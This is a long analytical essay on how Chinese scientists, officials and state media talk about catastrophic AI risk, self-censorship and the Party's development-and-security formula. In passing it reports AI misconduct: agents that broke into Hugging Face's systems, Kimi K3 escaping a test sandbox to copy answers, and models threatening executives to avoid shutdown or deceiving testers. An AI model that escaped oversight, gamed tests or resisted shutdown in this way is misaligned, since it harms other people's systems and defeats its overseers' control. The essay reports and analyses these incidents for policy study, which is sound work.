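By June 2024 Yao had signed two IDAIS statements on catastrophic risk and, judging by Xi's letter, still had Xi's favour. Sheehan mentioned the letter in his interview with Colville when explaining whom China's leaders listen to. Party organisations also circulated it. Eight days after Xi wrote it, a college of Nanjing Medical University included the text in study material for a meeting of its leaders.

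The following month, Yao told the Shanghai conference that humans could be eliminated. Universities were holding him up as an example on Xi's authority, which probably protected him from any official who wanted to punish him for saying it. A less famous professor who said the same thing would not have that protection.

### The response to American calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 state media had to respond to a warning from abroad. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking leading companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly supported him. *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), an article on the nationalist Chinese news site 观察者网, summarises his three steps: outside safety assessments, common standards among leading companies in democracies, and finally coordination between governments with different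 political systems.

Amodei also wanted democracies to stay ahead of China while slowing down. He asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making machines from China, stop Chinese companies from "distilling" American models (training their own models on the American models' answers), and prevent theft of the models themselves.

Chinese officials were warning about some of the same dangers that month, as the table shows.

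| Date (September 2026) | Official warnings about AI | Official attacks on the American proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, urges vigilance over models that escape test environments and attack real systems | – |
| 13 | State security minister Chen Yixin warns about advanced American models | Global Times: a "Cold War playbook" |
| 14 | Updated safety framework warns of "recursive self-improvement" | *China Daily*: a "coordinated play"; foreign ministry: "fearmongering" |
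| 15 | – | Global Times: Amodei wants to protect a monopoly; foreign ministry: a few countries or companies cannot solve the problem alone |

Wang made his remark, reported in Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The new framework was even closer to Amodei's argument, because he had also cited recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves itself, as a reason to slow down. The framework's drafters wrote that the speed and direction of the technology might exceed human control, according to *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

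The newspapers did not deny the risk either. The Chinese text of the Global Times commentary, reposted by 北京日报 as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), accepts that AI has brought a danger of loss of control and calls it a problem for all humanity. It complains that Amodei wants to contain China while he talks about everyone's safety, and argues that excluding China would make loss of control more likely.

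*China Daily* accused the American executives of trying to blunt China's progress, get favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. But it said China and the United States should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times who now comments on his own account, took the danger of runaway AI more seriously than many Americans did, but he treated it as an American failing. He wrote on 13 September that American AI showed signs of betraying humans. He compared it to a huge brain with a feeble body, shut up at home with nothing to do until it makes trouble. He considered Chinese AI healthier because it is busy in factories, banks and hospitals.

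### What the foreign ministry called "fearmongering"

Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun objected to people who spread "threat narratives" (威胁叙事), according to *中国外交部：散播AI威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, a report in 联合早报, Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper. The Chinese phrase is narrower than the translation "fearmongering", which sounds like an attack on anyone who says AI could destroy humanity, including Yao and Zeng.

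Guo was answering a Reuters journalist who had asked about the slowdown and about the claim that a Chinese lead in AI could threaten American national security, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *狠踩大陸AI發展？科技巨頭拋「AI減速論」 環球時報指是冷戰劇本*. So he was probably thinking mainly of China, not AI, as the supposed threat.

The Global Times itself was inconsistent about what Guo was replying to. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) presents his reply as a response to the slowdown narrative. Two days later, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (Global Times, 2026) presents it as an answer to the claim about Chinese dominance. A Chinese scientist who read only the first article might reasonably conclude that calling for a slowdown had become less safe.

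### Slowing down, or slowing down on American terms

State media seem selective about which warnings of AI risk they repeat. They have repeated warnings from speakers who went on to ask for cooperation, as Zeng did in 2023, but they attacked Amodei's essay, in which he used a warning to demand a slowdown. However, the essay is a poor test because Amodei also proposed export controls, which Chinese editors had every reason to reject whatever they thought about a slower pace.

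When the 2023 pause letter appeared, however, *Wen Hui Bao* let Zeng defend it at length. That letter had no clauses aimed at China, but a pause would also have hurt Chinese companies much less in 2023 than in 2026. Editors may have become less tolerant of slowing down in general, or they may have objected only to Amodei's version.

OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*, a South Korean analysis, favours the second explanation, that Beijing objected less to a speed limit than to American companies setting it. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, made a similar point in 联合早报's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争*. He said both countries accept that safety matters but disagree about how it relates to development and who defines the rules.

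Some of the objections also apply to proposals that Chinese scientists have signed. Liu Dian of Fudan University told the Global Times that safety tests and outside audits would hurt newcomers more than established companies. The IDAIS statement from Oxford, which Yao and Zeng signed, called for independent audits. China's own standards allow developers to commission safety assessments from third parties, according to NDTV, so Beijing does not object to outside assessments in general.

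*美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), reposted from a WeChat account by the commercial technology site 虎嗅网, goes further than the official papers. It compares a joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a famous feast in Chinese history where the host planned to have his guest killed. The writer argues that Americans will call China irresponsible if it refuses to join, but that tests, monitoring of computing power and outside verification will turn American standards into world rules and hold China back if it accepts. The same argument would apply to almost any verified agreement, including the verifiable red lines that Yao, Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang supported in Shanghai in 2025.

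One Tsinghua expert seems to have both warned about AI risk and questioned Anthropic's motives. MIRI quotes Xiao Qian, of the university's Center for International Security and Strategy, arguing in April 2025 that China and the United States should rebuild trust to deal with AI's "existential risks". CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”* reports that she told the Global Times in September 2026 that commercial pressure from cheap Chinese models explained Amodei's position. CoinGape is a cryptocurrency site and not a strong source. If the report is right, she may still hold her earlier view, since a person can both fear AI and distrust Anthropic.

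Not all the hostility came from the state. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who expects AI to surpass him at his own job within about a year. He wants the best AI to be open and cheap, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He breaks off a remark about communism because he is worried about the censors, but shows no such worry when he predicts superhuman AI.

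In *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*, Hu (2026) admits that some people in China's technology circles had followed Amodei's reasoning and saw slowing frontier AI as a way to protect humanity. He writes that he respects them and believes Amodei sincerely wants to reduce the risk, but he then accuses Amodei of building a "cage" for Chinese AI. Hu tries to change the sympathisers' minds and does not suggest silencing them.

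### Readers at home and readers abroad

An English-language article in a Chinese state newspaper shows what its editors want foreigners to think about China. It is weak evidence of what Chinese people are allowed to hear, because few of them read it. *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, points out that Chinese state outlets have told English-speaking readers about the electricity that American data centres use. It concludes that Beijing wants fewer American data centres built, which is possible, though American newspapers have also complained about their electricity bills.

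An article in Chinese is harder to dismiss as a show for foreigners than one in English. If *People's Daily* prints a professor's fear of losing control of AI, officials and other professors learn that they can discuss the subject. Xue's interview is therefore better evidence that scientists have political room to speak than Zeng's article in the Global Times, although Zeng's language was stronger.

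By this standard, the September attacks were meant for both audiences, since the "Cold War playbook" commentary ran in Chinese and English. The offer to cooperate appeared in *China Daily*, which is aimed mostly at foreigners, but not in the Chinese text of the commentary. This difference could mean that Beijing sounds friendlier abroad than at home, though another state newspaper provides a counterexample.

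In *谁才是全球AI领域的“超级反派”？*, published in *Science and Technology Daily* in July 2026, Hu Dingkun (2026) told Chinese readers that the United States uses "safety" as a pretext for keeping its best models from other countries. He then called on China and the United States to manage AI's risks together. About two weeks later the newspaper published an English version, *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026). It seems a state newspaper can attack American talk of safety and still call for cooperation on it, whether its readers are Chinese or foreign.

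Ordinary news coverage also brought the American warnings to Chinese readers. The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-owned Shanghai outlet, reported in *三巨头齐踩刹车，AI扩张会减速吗* (2026) that a former Anthropic employee had warned of an AI "doomsday" and that Amodei had then called for a slowdown. 观察者网 mocked Amodei for fearing both runaway AI and Chinese competition, but also reported a Reuters commentator's view that AI may already have begun to slip out of control.

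A more informative test would be how Chinese-language state media react when a Chinese scientist asks Chinese laboratories to stop. Zeng came close at the Sanders panel in April 2026, when he said that "we should stop superintelligence", but he was speaking in English to an American audience. If a central newspaper printed that demand in Chinese, it would suggest much more freedom to speak than anything in the table of amplification does. If the newspaper attacked the scientist by name for making it, other scientists would know they could no longer safely repeat it.

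## What the scientists do not say

If a central newspaper attacked a scientist by name, colleagues would probably drop the subject without anyone ordering them to, and foreigners would see only that nobody talked about it. Silence could therefore be evidence of limits on speech that leave no deleted posts. But people leave things unsaid for many reasons, and it is hard to establish that somebody has said nothing.

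### Five awkward subjects

A full account of catastrophic AI risk would include dangers that governments create on purpose. Five subjects would be especially awkward for a Chinese scientist to discuss: AI-enabled surveillance and repression, the Chinese military's use of AI, the use of AI to keep the Party in power permanently, the faults of named Chinese laboratories, and a halt to China's own work on the most advanced models.

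Surveillance and lasting one-party power do not quite fit the definition of catastrophic risk, since some people would still control the AI, but they could be just as hard to undo. Wang points out that citizens who oppose facial recognition or predictive policing have to find one another, communicate and act together. AI surveillance helps the state see each of these steps, so the more it uses such tools, the harder it becomes to organise against them. Her argument implies that this could make one-party rule permanent, though she does not claim that it would.

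| Subject | Closest known statement by any of the seven | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and repression | Five signed the 2025 red lines call, whose examples include a ban on mass surveillance | The organisers endorse no particular red line |
| China's military AI | Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI should not control nuclear weapons | Any comment on China's own forces |
| Lasting one-party power | None known | Everything |
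| Faults of named Chinese laboratories | Zhou Bowen's laboratory has helped publish tests of Chinese models | Criticism in a scientist's own name |
| A halt to China's frontier work | Zeng said "we should stop superintelligence"; Yao signed a call to prohibit it | A demand addressed to China in particular |

The last column is provisional because a gap in the table may only mean that nobody has looked. To show that Zeng has never criticised police cameras, for example, a researcher would have to search in Chinese for his name with the usual terms, then check lectures and WeChat posts that may have left little trace. No such survey of the seven seems to exist.

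Some of the scientists have come close to the awkward subjects. According to Logogram, Zhang Bo wants "legal constraints and public opinion supervision" to prevent people from misusing AI. In principle this would apply to the police too, but the misuse he called a serious present danger was deepfake fraud.

Criticising the state's own surveillance is riskier, as Weibo's treatment of Lao Dongyan showed. Wang also describes a man who dressed as a surveillance camera for Shanghai's Halloween celebrations in 2023. Police questioned him, and the public never learned what happened to him. The costume may not have been the only reason they questioned him, because witnesses saw the authorities breaking up crowds that night.

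Chinese scientists can safely give general warnings about military AI because the foreign ministry's own diplomats give them too. In September 2026, Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, The Straits Times reported.

Chinese scientists have argued about a halt more openly. Zhou Zhihua, who is not one of the seven, advised Chinese colleagues in 2018 not to work on AGI. Huang Tiejun signed the pause letter but later preferred stronger defences. He said in 2025 that one should not blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp. Elmgren replies in Logogram that even a six-month pause is a break in the sharpening.

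### Kimi K3 and the American incidents

Events in the summer of 2026 allow a rough test of how Chinese experts discuss a named Chinese laboratory. On 7 August, Frontier Security, an American company, reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got out of a closed test environment and found the answers to the test online. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Frontier ran the test independently, using free software from Britain's AI Security Institute, though some reports connect the test with the British government. The institute called Frontier's account inaccurate and irresponsible, and said the company had set up the software wrongly. Frontier answered that it had used the default settings.

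Chinese readers could follow all of this. The business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported both sides in *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) and asked Moonshot for comment, but the company declined. Wang Tiezhen, who used to work for Hugging Face in Asia-Pacific, told the newspaper that K3 had only used a connection that was already open and had attacked nobody. He still recommended that independent bodies audit AI companies before their models become better at attacking computer systems.

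Other coverage was lighter. 衡宇 (2026) joked in *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* that K3 had lost control only a little, because it was just sneaking a look at the answers.

The American incidents got more official attention. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. According to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, state-led accounts on Weibo promoted the hashtag "OpenAI lost control of its model" and another saying that Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model for help. Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day", although Hugging Face seems to have used it mostly to investigate the attack afterwards. ChinaTalk does not assume that Beijing ordered this coverage, since patriotic stories also attract readers.

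The experts' comments were calmer than the hashtags. In *OpenAI承认其模型失控 专家：AI安全治理迫在眉睫* (2026), from state television's news service 央视新闻, the digital economy scholar Liu Xingliang said the agents' behaviour showed growing ability, not growing consciousness. He asked for tougher tests before release and praised OpenAI and Hugging Face for investigating together. Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, worried most about the agents' persistence, because a machine that never tires can fail thousands of times and still get in. Huang Wenhong, who works at a research institute under the industry ministry, wanted automatic circuit breakers and advised treating every AI agent as a possible insider threat.

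Chinese coverage was gentler on K3 than on OpenAI, but the incidents were also very different. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, while K3 copied some answers, and even the British institute thought the tester was at fault. Even a Chinese commentator with complete freedom might have treated K3 more mildly. 每日经济新闻 used the occasion to stress that Chinese models are much worse at cyberattacks than American ones. But it also reported the unwelcome finding, from a British and American evaluation, that K3 had completed a simulated attack on a company network from beginning to end in one of ten attempts.

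Chinese companies and researchers can evidently also discuss some faults of Chinese models. About ten days before Frontier's report, Moonshot wrote that more capable agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may try to cheat, and that agents had repeatedly crashed its earlier test systems by doing unexpected things. At the end of July, a Tsinghua team proposed a framework for predicting loss-of-control behaviour, according to 机器之心, a Chinese AI news site. The article's keywords include the Chinese models Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax, so the team may have tested them.

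每日经济新闻 reports that 29 members of the US House of Representatives publicly pressed OpenAI to explain how it had monitored its agents. The newspaper does not mention any Chinese official questioning Moonshot, though a regulator could have done so privately.

None of the seven scientists is known to have commented on K3. No comment by Zeng or Xue has come to light on the Hugging Face attack a few weeks earlier either, although it was far more serious and a Chinese scientist could have criticised OpenAI for it without any risk. If neither man commented on the attack, their silence about K3 needs no special explanation.

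### When silence is evidence

Silence is strong evidence of constraint only if the person would probably have spoken if free to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scientist is equally likely to be free or constrained on some subject. If a free scientist would comment 80 per cent of the time and a constrained one 10 per cent, silence raises the probability of constraint from 50 to about 82 per cent. If they would comment only 5 and 1 per cent of the time, silence raises it to just 51 per cent.

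To interpret a scientist's silence, outsiders have to estimate how likely the scientist would be to speak if free to do so. The best evidence is a change in the scientist's own behaviour, such as dropping a favourite subject just after a colleague got into trouble for it. Discussing a danger abroad but never at home, or avoiding a direct question, is also informative. Outsiders can infer almost nothing from the silence of a scientist who has never discussed a subject or been asked about it.

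### Five reasons for saying nothing

Self-censorship is a likely explanation for scientists' silence on subjects that have got others into trouble. A Tsinghua professor knows what happened to Lao and Xu Zhangrun, and can guess that an essay on AI and one-party rule would be received worse than either's work. Elmgren therefore treats a lack of open disagreement as weak evidence of agreement.

Lack of expertise explains some gaps better than others. Yao is a computer scientist and probably knows little more about Chinese weapons than a newspaper reader does. If he did know more, it would probably be secret. Lack of expertise is a much weaker explanation for Zeng and Xue's apparent silence on surveillance, because Zeng works on AI ethics and Xue studies how governments handle technology. If a proper search confirmed their silence, it would be better evidence of constraint than Yao's silence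 on weapons.

A scientist may also stay silent out of indifference. Someone who expects superintelligence within twenty years could regard face recognition as a small problem by comparison, and might ignore it whatever country they worked in.

Some of the seven may agree with the state, though foreign readers find this explanation harder to accept. They may think that cameras reduce crime, or that a strong Party is the best protection against dangerous AI, in which case they would have no criticism to withhold. Yao told Xi that he was determined to contribute to China's "great rejuvenation".

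Finally, scientists may prefer to give some advice in private. Xue advises the State Council, and the IDAIS scientists presented their Beijing statement to officials in person. If Xue learned of a dangerous fault in a Chinese model, he could achieve more by calling a ministry than by embarrassing the company in an interview. Outsiders could look for new rules on the problem soon afterwards, but they would rarely be able to trace one to his call.

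These explanations can also be true at the same time. A scientist may give advice privately because public criticism is dangerous, and one who has avoided a subject for twenty years may have stopped thinking about it.

### Western scientists leave things out too

Western academics could criticise the American companies by name that summer. David Krueger, who had spoken on the Sanders panel, said of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it", according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to the phrase "loss of human control" because the models had been pursuing a task people gave them. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens called the companies' explanations plausible but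 said the public could not fully verify them.

All three work outside the companies they were discussing. People inside have more to lose, but outsiders cannot tell why nobody at Meta or xAI had signed the superintelligence statement by November 2025, just as they cannot tell why Zhou Bowen did not sign in Shanghai. Ridicule may also discourage people from speaking. Mickens recalls that as recently as 2025 some people dismissed his group's work on containing AI models as protection against "a sci-fi eventuality".

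Western scientists therefore also have reasons to avoid some subjects, and it would be unfair to expect Chinese scientists to cover every danger when few Western ones do. But an American professor who attacks the government's use of AI might lose a grant or a consulting contract, while a Chinese professor could lose the right to teach, as Xu did.

### Whom a warning blames

What Chinese scientists can say seems to depend more on whom a warning blames than on how terrible the danger is, as the contrast between Lao and the seven suggested. They can talk about human extinction and criticise American companies, and they can complain that Chinese companies in general neglect safety, as Huang and Zeng have done. Even a named Chinese model is open to some criticism, at least when the incident is minor. But censors have acted when someone accused the police or the internet regulator.

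There is no comparable case for China's military AI or for the use of AI to support one-party rule. It is reasonable to think both are off limits, given the rule against contradicting the Party leadership and the punishment of scholars who criticised it on other subjects. But this is an inference from how the authorities treat political speech generally, and nobody seems to have tested it with a statement about AI.

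We can't infer much from these omissions about whether the scientists mean what they do say. A scientist who fears both superintelligence and police surveillance, but can safely discuss only superintelligence, can still be sincere about it, and might give the same speech as a colleague who has no worries about the police. An insincere scientist would avoid surveillance too, so the omission hardly helps to distinguish sincere scientists from insincere ones. It does make it harder to know what the scientists fear most, because the danger they talk about may only be the worst one they can safely mention.

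## How warnings are fitted to the formula of development and security

Scientists who keep to safe subjects still have to choose their words carefully. They often pair a warning with praise for AI's benefits, or with a promise that safety will help the technology grow. This follows a standing instruction that Chinese officials and professors know well, though foreign readers may see only timidity or propaganda.

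### The formula and its rival

The development-and-security formula (统筹发展和安全) is the Party's instruction to pursue development and security together. It grew out of the broad idea of national security that Xi set out in April 2014, when he called development the foundation of security and security the condition of development. His October 2017 report to the Party congress made coordinating the two a major principle of government. In 2020 the leadership gave the formula its own section in the proposals for the next five-year plan.

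The formula originated outside AI but soon entered AI policy. The CAC's generative AI rules of July 2023 commit the state to giving development and security equal weight. CnAISDA's name also pairs the two. Its Chinese name puts development first, judging by Singer and colleagues' literal translation, while its English name puts safety first.

The formula gives no rule for when development and security conflict, but a rival slogan does. According to Sheehan, scholars and policy advisers often repeat an old Party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". If that is right, falling behind is itself a danger, and security is a reason to develop faster. A scientist who asks for a pause has to answer this argument, but one who asks only for more safety research does not.

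### One word for two dangers

The second half of the formula is *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, so a computer scientist who talks about AI safety uses the Party's word whether he means to or not. If he says, "We must not neglect *anquan* as we develop AI," an engineer may think of a model that resists being switched off, a censor may think of forbidden political content, and a police officer may think of foreign hackers. All three can agree with him, and he doesn't have to say which meaning he intended.

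The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so translators have to choose between them. In July 2025 Andrew Yao said at a Shanghai conference that *anquan* matters more in AI because nobody can guarantee it in theory. Jin translates the word as "AI safety", while GMT8 Press' *The AGI era is coming faster than we imagine* (2025) has "the security of AI" in what is evidently the same remark. One of Xi's standard phrases has the same ambiguity. DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* notes that the site translated it with "secure" in 2018, and that "safe" is also possible.

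Sheehan has pointed out that for years officials put the political meaning of *anquan* first. The CAC's first rules on algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations, but these were meant to prevent politically sensitive content and violations of citizens' rights. A company could pass one without anyone checking whether its system might deceive its operators.

The older meaning of "security" is still strong. Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China* describes an essay that state security minister Chen Yixin published in September 2026. Chen's main worry was that deepfakes and influence operations could ruin social stability. Cyberattacks came second, and he did not mention human extinction.

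Tsinghua's two notices about the London IDAIS statement show how a scientist's warning can be presented with an emphasis on either national security or loss of control. The Chinese notice, from Ya-Qin Zhang's institute, highlights the danger to national security (国家安全) and the prospect that groups with limited skills could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. The English notice, from Yao's institute, mentions loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems. The full Chinese statement also includes loss of control, but an official who read only the opening of the Chinese notice would have found a familiar security problem.

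This ambiguity helps scientists get a hearing from people who care mainly about the Party's security, but those people may approve a request for funding and then spend the money on content filters.

### Wordings that make a warning acceptable

Warnings often present safety as a condition of development. In January 2026 CAICT, the research academy under the industry ministry, published a report on governing AI *anquan*. It describes AI as a flywheel in which innovation leads to applications and applications lead to more innovation. CAICT argues that industry can grow sustainably "only when the 'safety core' is embedded in the 'development flywheel'". This predicts what will keep the industry healthy but doesn't oblige a company to stop if the safety core is missing, though a scientist who wanted such a rule could quote it.

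Another way to fit a warning to the formula is to call AI safety a global public good, meaning something that benefits every country whoever pays for it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory used the idea in a July 2024 report. That September, International Dialogues on AI Safety announced its Venice statement with the words "AI safety a 'global public good'". The following April, Xi told the Politburo that "artificial intelligence can be a global public good that benefits mankind". Scott Singer, writing in DigiChina, sees this language as borrowed from international statements such as the Venice one.

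He may be right about the phrase, though Xi had already promised in May 2020 to make a Chinese Covid vaccine a global public good. But the scientists had called *safety* the public good, which is an argument for funding safety research and sharing the results. Xi applied the phrase to AI itself, which is an argument for giving poorer countries access to the technology. Premier Li Qiang took the same line that July. According to Geopolitechs (2025), the first of his three suggestions was to make AI accessible to all. A government could follow that line by exporting cheap models without funding any safety tests.

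The word "controllable" has a similar problem. Xi told the same Politburo session in April 2025 that AI must be "safe, reliable, and controllable", which sounds like the scientists' demand for human control. But he also wanted "independent and controllable" (自主可控) chips and software, where the word means free of foreign dependence. People who want more Chinese chips may therefore support a professor's call for controllable AI.

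Speakers can also blame the danger on rivalry between countries, or on one country's monopoly. "Better slow than sorry", a China Daily article on superintelligence published on 13 February 2026, said that humanity must keep AI development "from turning into an 'arms race'". The state newspaper could recommend going slowly because it blamed competition rather than any Chinese developer. Chen's essay of September 2026 opposed letting one country monopolise AI, which Thorbecke reads as a jab at the United States. The usual remedy for rivalry or monopoly is a treaty or an international body, so Chinese laboratories needn't change anything until other countries agree.

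Zeng Yi is subtler in his wording and distinguishes AGI from superintelligence. In a dialogue with the newspaper commentator Peng Fei, published by the news site 环球网, he described AGI as a tool with many potential uses. He said superintelligence would be close to a living thing and much harder to control, and that even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could lead to catastrophe. This distinction lets him oppose superintelligence without opposing the AI that the government wants. It also fits the policy described in DigiChina by Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, who thinks officials tacitly support AGI provided it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms.

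The division may not hold, however, because if AGI can improve itself, the useful tool could quickly become the dangerous one. Zeng's own examples of bad behaviour also suggest this, since they come from existing language models, which have deceived people to avoid being replaced and hidden misconduct when they detected that they were being tested.

### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line

Zhou Bowen's "AI-45° law", that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, comes closest to putting the formula on a graph. If capability runs along the bottom of the graph and safety up the side, a laboratory that obeys the law draws a line at 45 degrees. In symbols, with *S* for safety and *C* for capability:

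change in *S* ÷ change in *C* = 1

Neither development nor *anquan* gets priority, just as in the Party's formula.

Taken strictly, this would require a laboratory to measure safety as carefully as capability. If safety research stalled, the laboratory would have to hold capability back until safety caught up, which amounts to a conditional pause. On a looser reading, it only has to put more effort into safety. Zhou's laboratory has done that, but it is not known to have held back a model to stay on the line.

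The strict version is also hard to apply because safety and capability have no common unit. If a laboratory doubles the number of points on its safety scale, the same work produces a line at about 63 degrees. And equal progress does not close an existing gap. Suppose, with invented scores, that capability stands at 60 and safety at 20, and both rise by ten points a year. After four years they stand at 100 and 60, so safety is still 40 points behind even though the laboratory has followed the law exactly.

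According to Logogram, the paper that proposed the law offers a "causal ladder" of safety techniques, but this does not replace a common unit. Techniques on the lowest level train a system to behave roughly as its developers want. Those on the middle level let people intervene and correct the system, and those on the top level let the system check its own conduct against the values it is supposed to have. As systems become more autonomous, safety should depend more on the upper levels. But the paper rated OpenAI's o1, then a new model, as having already reached part of the top level. A laboratory that graded itself this generously could easily believe it was near the line.

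Other Chinese scientists have backed demands that are easier to check, because an auditor could compare them with a laboratory's accounts. The first IDAIS statement called for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and Huang Tiejun wanted as much investment in addressing risk as in development.

### Andrew Yao in June and July 2025

Yao spoke about runaway AI twice within about five weeks in the summer of 2025. He gave the June speech in Chinese. He made the July remarks at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an international event, and they reached foreign readers through English-language news. Journalists and others translated the quotations, so a difference of one adjective between them means little.

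| | June 2025, speech in Chinese | July 2025, remarks published in English |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" | AGI "may be smarter than humans" and difficult to control |
| Remedy | Attention to "existential risks" | Better safety governance, as a long-term project |
| Development | Not mentioned in the passages that MIRI and Jamestown cite | AGI will bring "numerous commercial applications", which make safety more important |
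| Source | MIRI; Jamestown Foundation | Jin; GMT8 Press |

The June speech was more vivid. According to the Jamestown Foundation's summary, Yao described a model that tried to avoid being shut down by sending threatening emails to company executives. A reader of Jamestown's article translated more of the Chinese news report, including a question about whether humans will still be able to control AI as its abilities grow and a description of such behaviour as proof that AI is "overstepping its boundaries". The example closely resembles a test, set in a fictional company with fictional staff, that Anthropic had published the month before. Yao was thus using American evidence to frighten a Chinese audience, and the example did not reflect badly on any Chinese laboratory.

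The July warning described the danger in more general terms and put development first. MIRI was collecting signs that China would cooperate on AI risk, so it had little reason to quote anything Yao said in June about economic benefits. The contrast between the two columns is therefore probably smaller than it looks.

Both are vague about remedies. Yao made his clearest demand that summer in a statement agreed with foreigners at the IDAIS meeting that ended in Shanghai the day before the conference. He and the other signatories wanted red lines that an international body could help verify.

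### Packaging, belief or repetition

If Yao talks about development to protect himself while holding a sharper view, he should do it most when officials are listening, and that talk should be easy to remove. The timing of his July remarks fits the first prediction. He spoke on the day Li Qiang opened the conference with a speech about AI as a public good, so he had good reason to sound constructive. His choice of language fits it less well, because he made his blunter remarks in Chinese, where such protection should matter most.

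The second part fits Yao's July remarks badly, because development is part of his reason for worrying. He reasoned that companies will put AI to many uses and that AI, unlike a traditional algorithm, has no theoretical guarantee of safety, so more depends on getting safety right.

One would expect this from somebody who sincerely thinks the two aims are compatible. It also suggests that Yao was not merely repeating the official line, since a speaker doing that would use set phrases word for word and change them when the leaders did. His point about theoretical guarantees sounds like his own, because he made his name in theoretical computer science, where people prove what an algorithm will do before they trust it. Official language could still have influenced how he began and ended.

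A statement about what should happen if development and security conflict would be the most informative. The formula leaves that question open, so someone who is only repeating it has no answer to give. Someone who sincerely believes the two aims are compatible might say that they will not conflict, or that they will conflict only for certain systems. Someone with a stronger view would say, at least when speaking more freely, that development must stop. Yao did not address the question in the July remarks, but three months later he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees. He probably believes that useful AI and safety go together and that superintelligence is an exception, which would put his view close to Zeng's.

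It is harder to tell whether Zhou believes the formula. His law follows it so closely that it would read almost the same if he were only repeating it, and he isn't on the published lists of signatories to either call to stop. If he said publicly that a laboratory below the line must halt training, that would be good evidence of belief. CAICT's use of the formula is easier to explain, because a body under a ministry would use the official language whatever its staff thought.

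### Whether the framing weakens the demand

Scientists can use the formula without asking for less. When Zeng defended the pause letter in *Wen Hui Bao* in May 2023, he told Shen that every step forward in AI requires a step forward in thinking about ethics and safety. That is close to Zhou's law, which came more than a year later. He also called governance a compulsory question, not an optional one. This framing gave him a respectable reason to make a specific request, a six-month halt.

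The demand gets weaker when others repeat the framing but leave out the request, as happened when "global public good" was applied to AI itself instead of safety research. The formula also requires development and security at all times, so it allows at most a delay, not an unconditional stop. In the dialogue with Zeng, Peng described the superintelligence statement to Chinese readers as an appeal to "postpone" (暂缓) research and development, though the English text says "prohibition". His word is defensible, because the prohibition would end once its two conditions were met. But "postpone" suggests that the work will eventually go ahead, whereas under the statement it might never resume.
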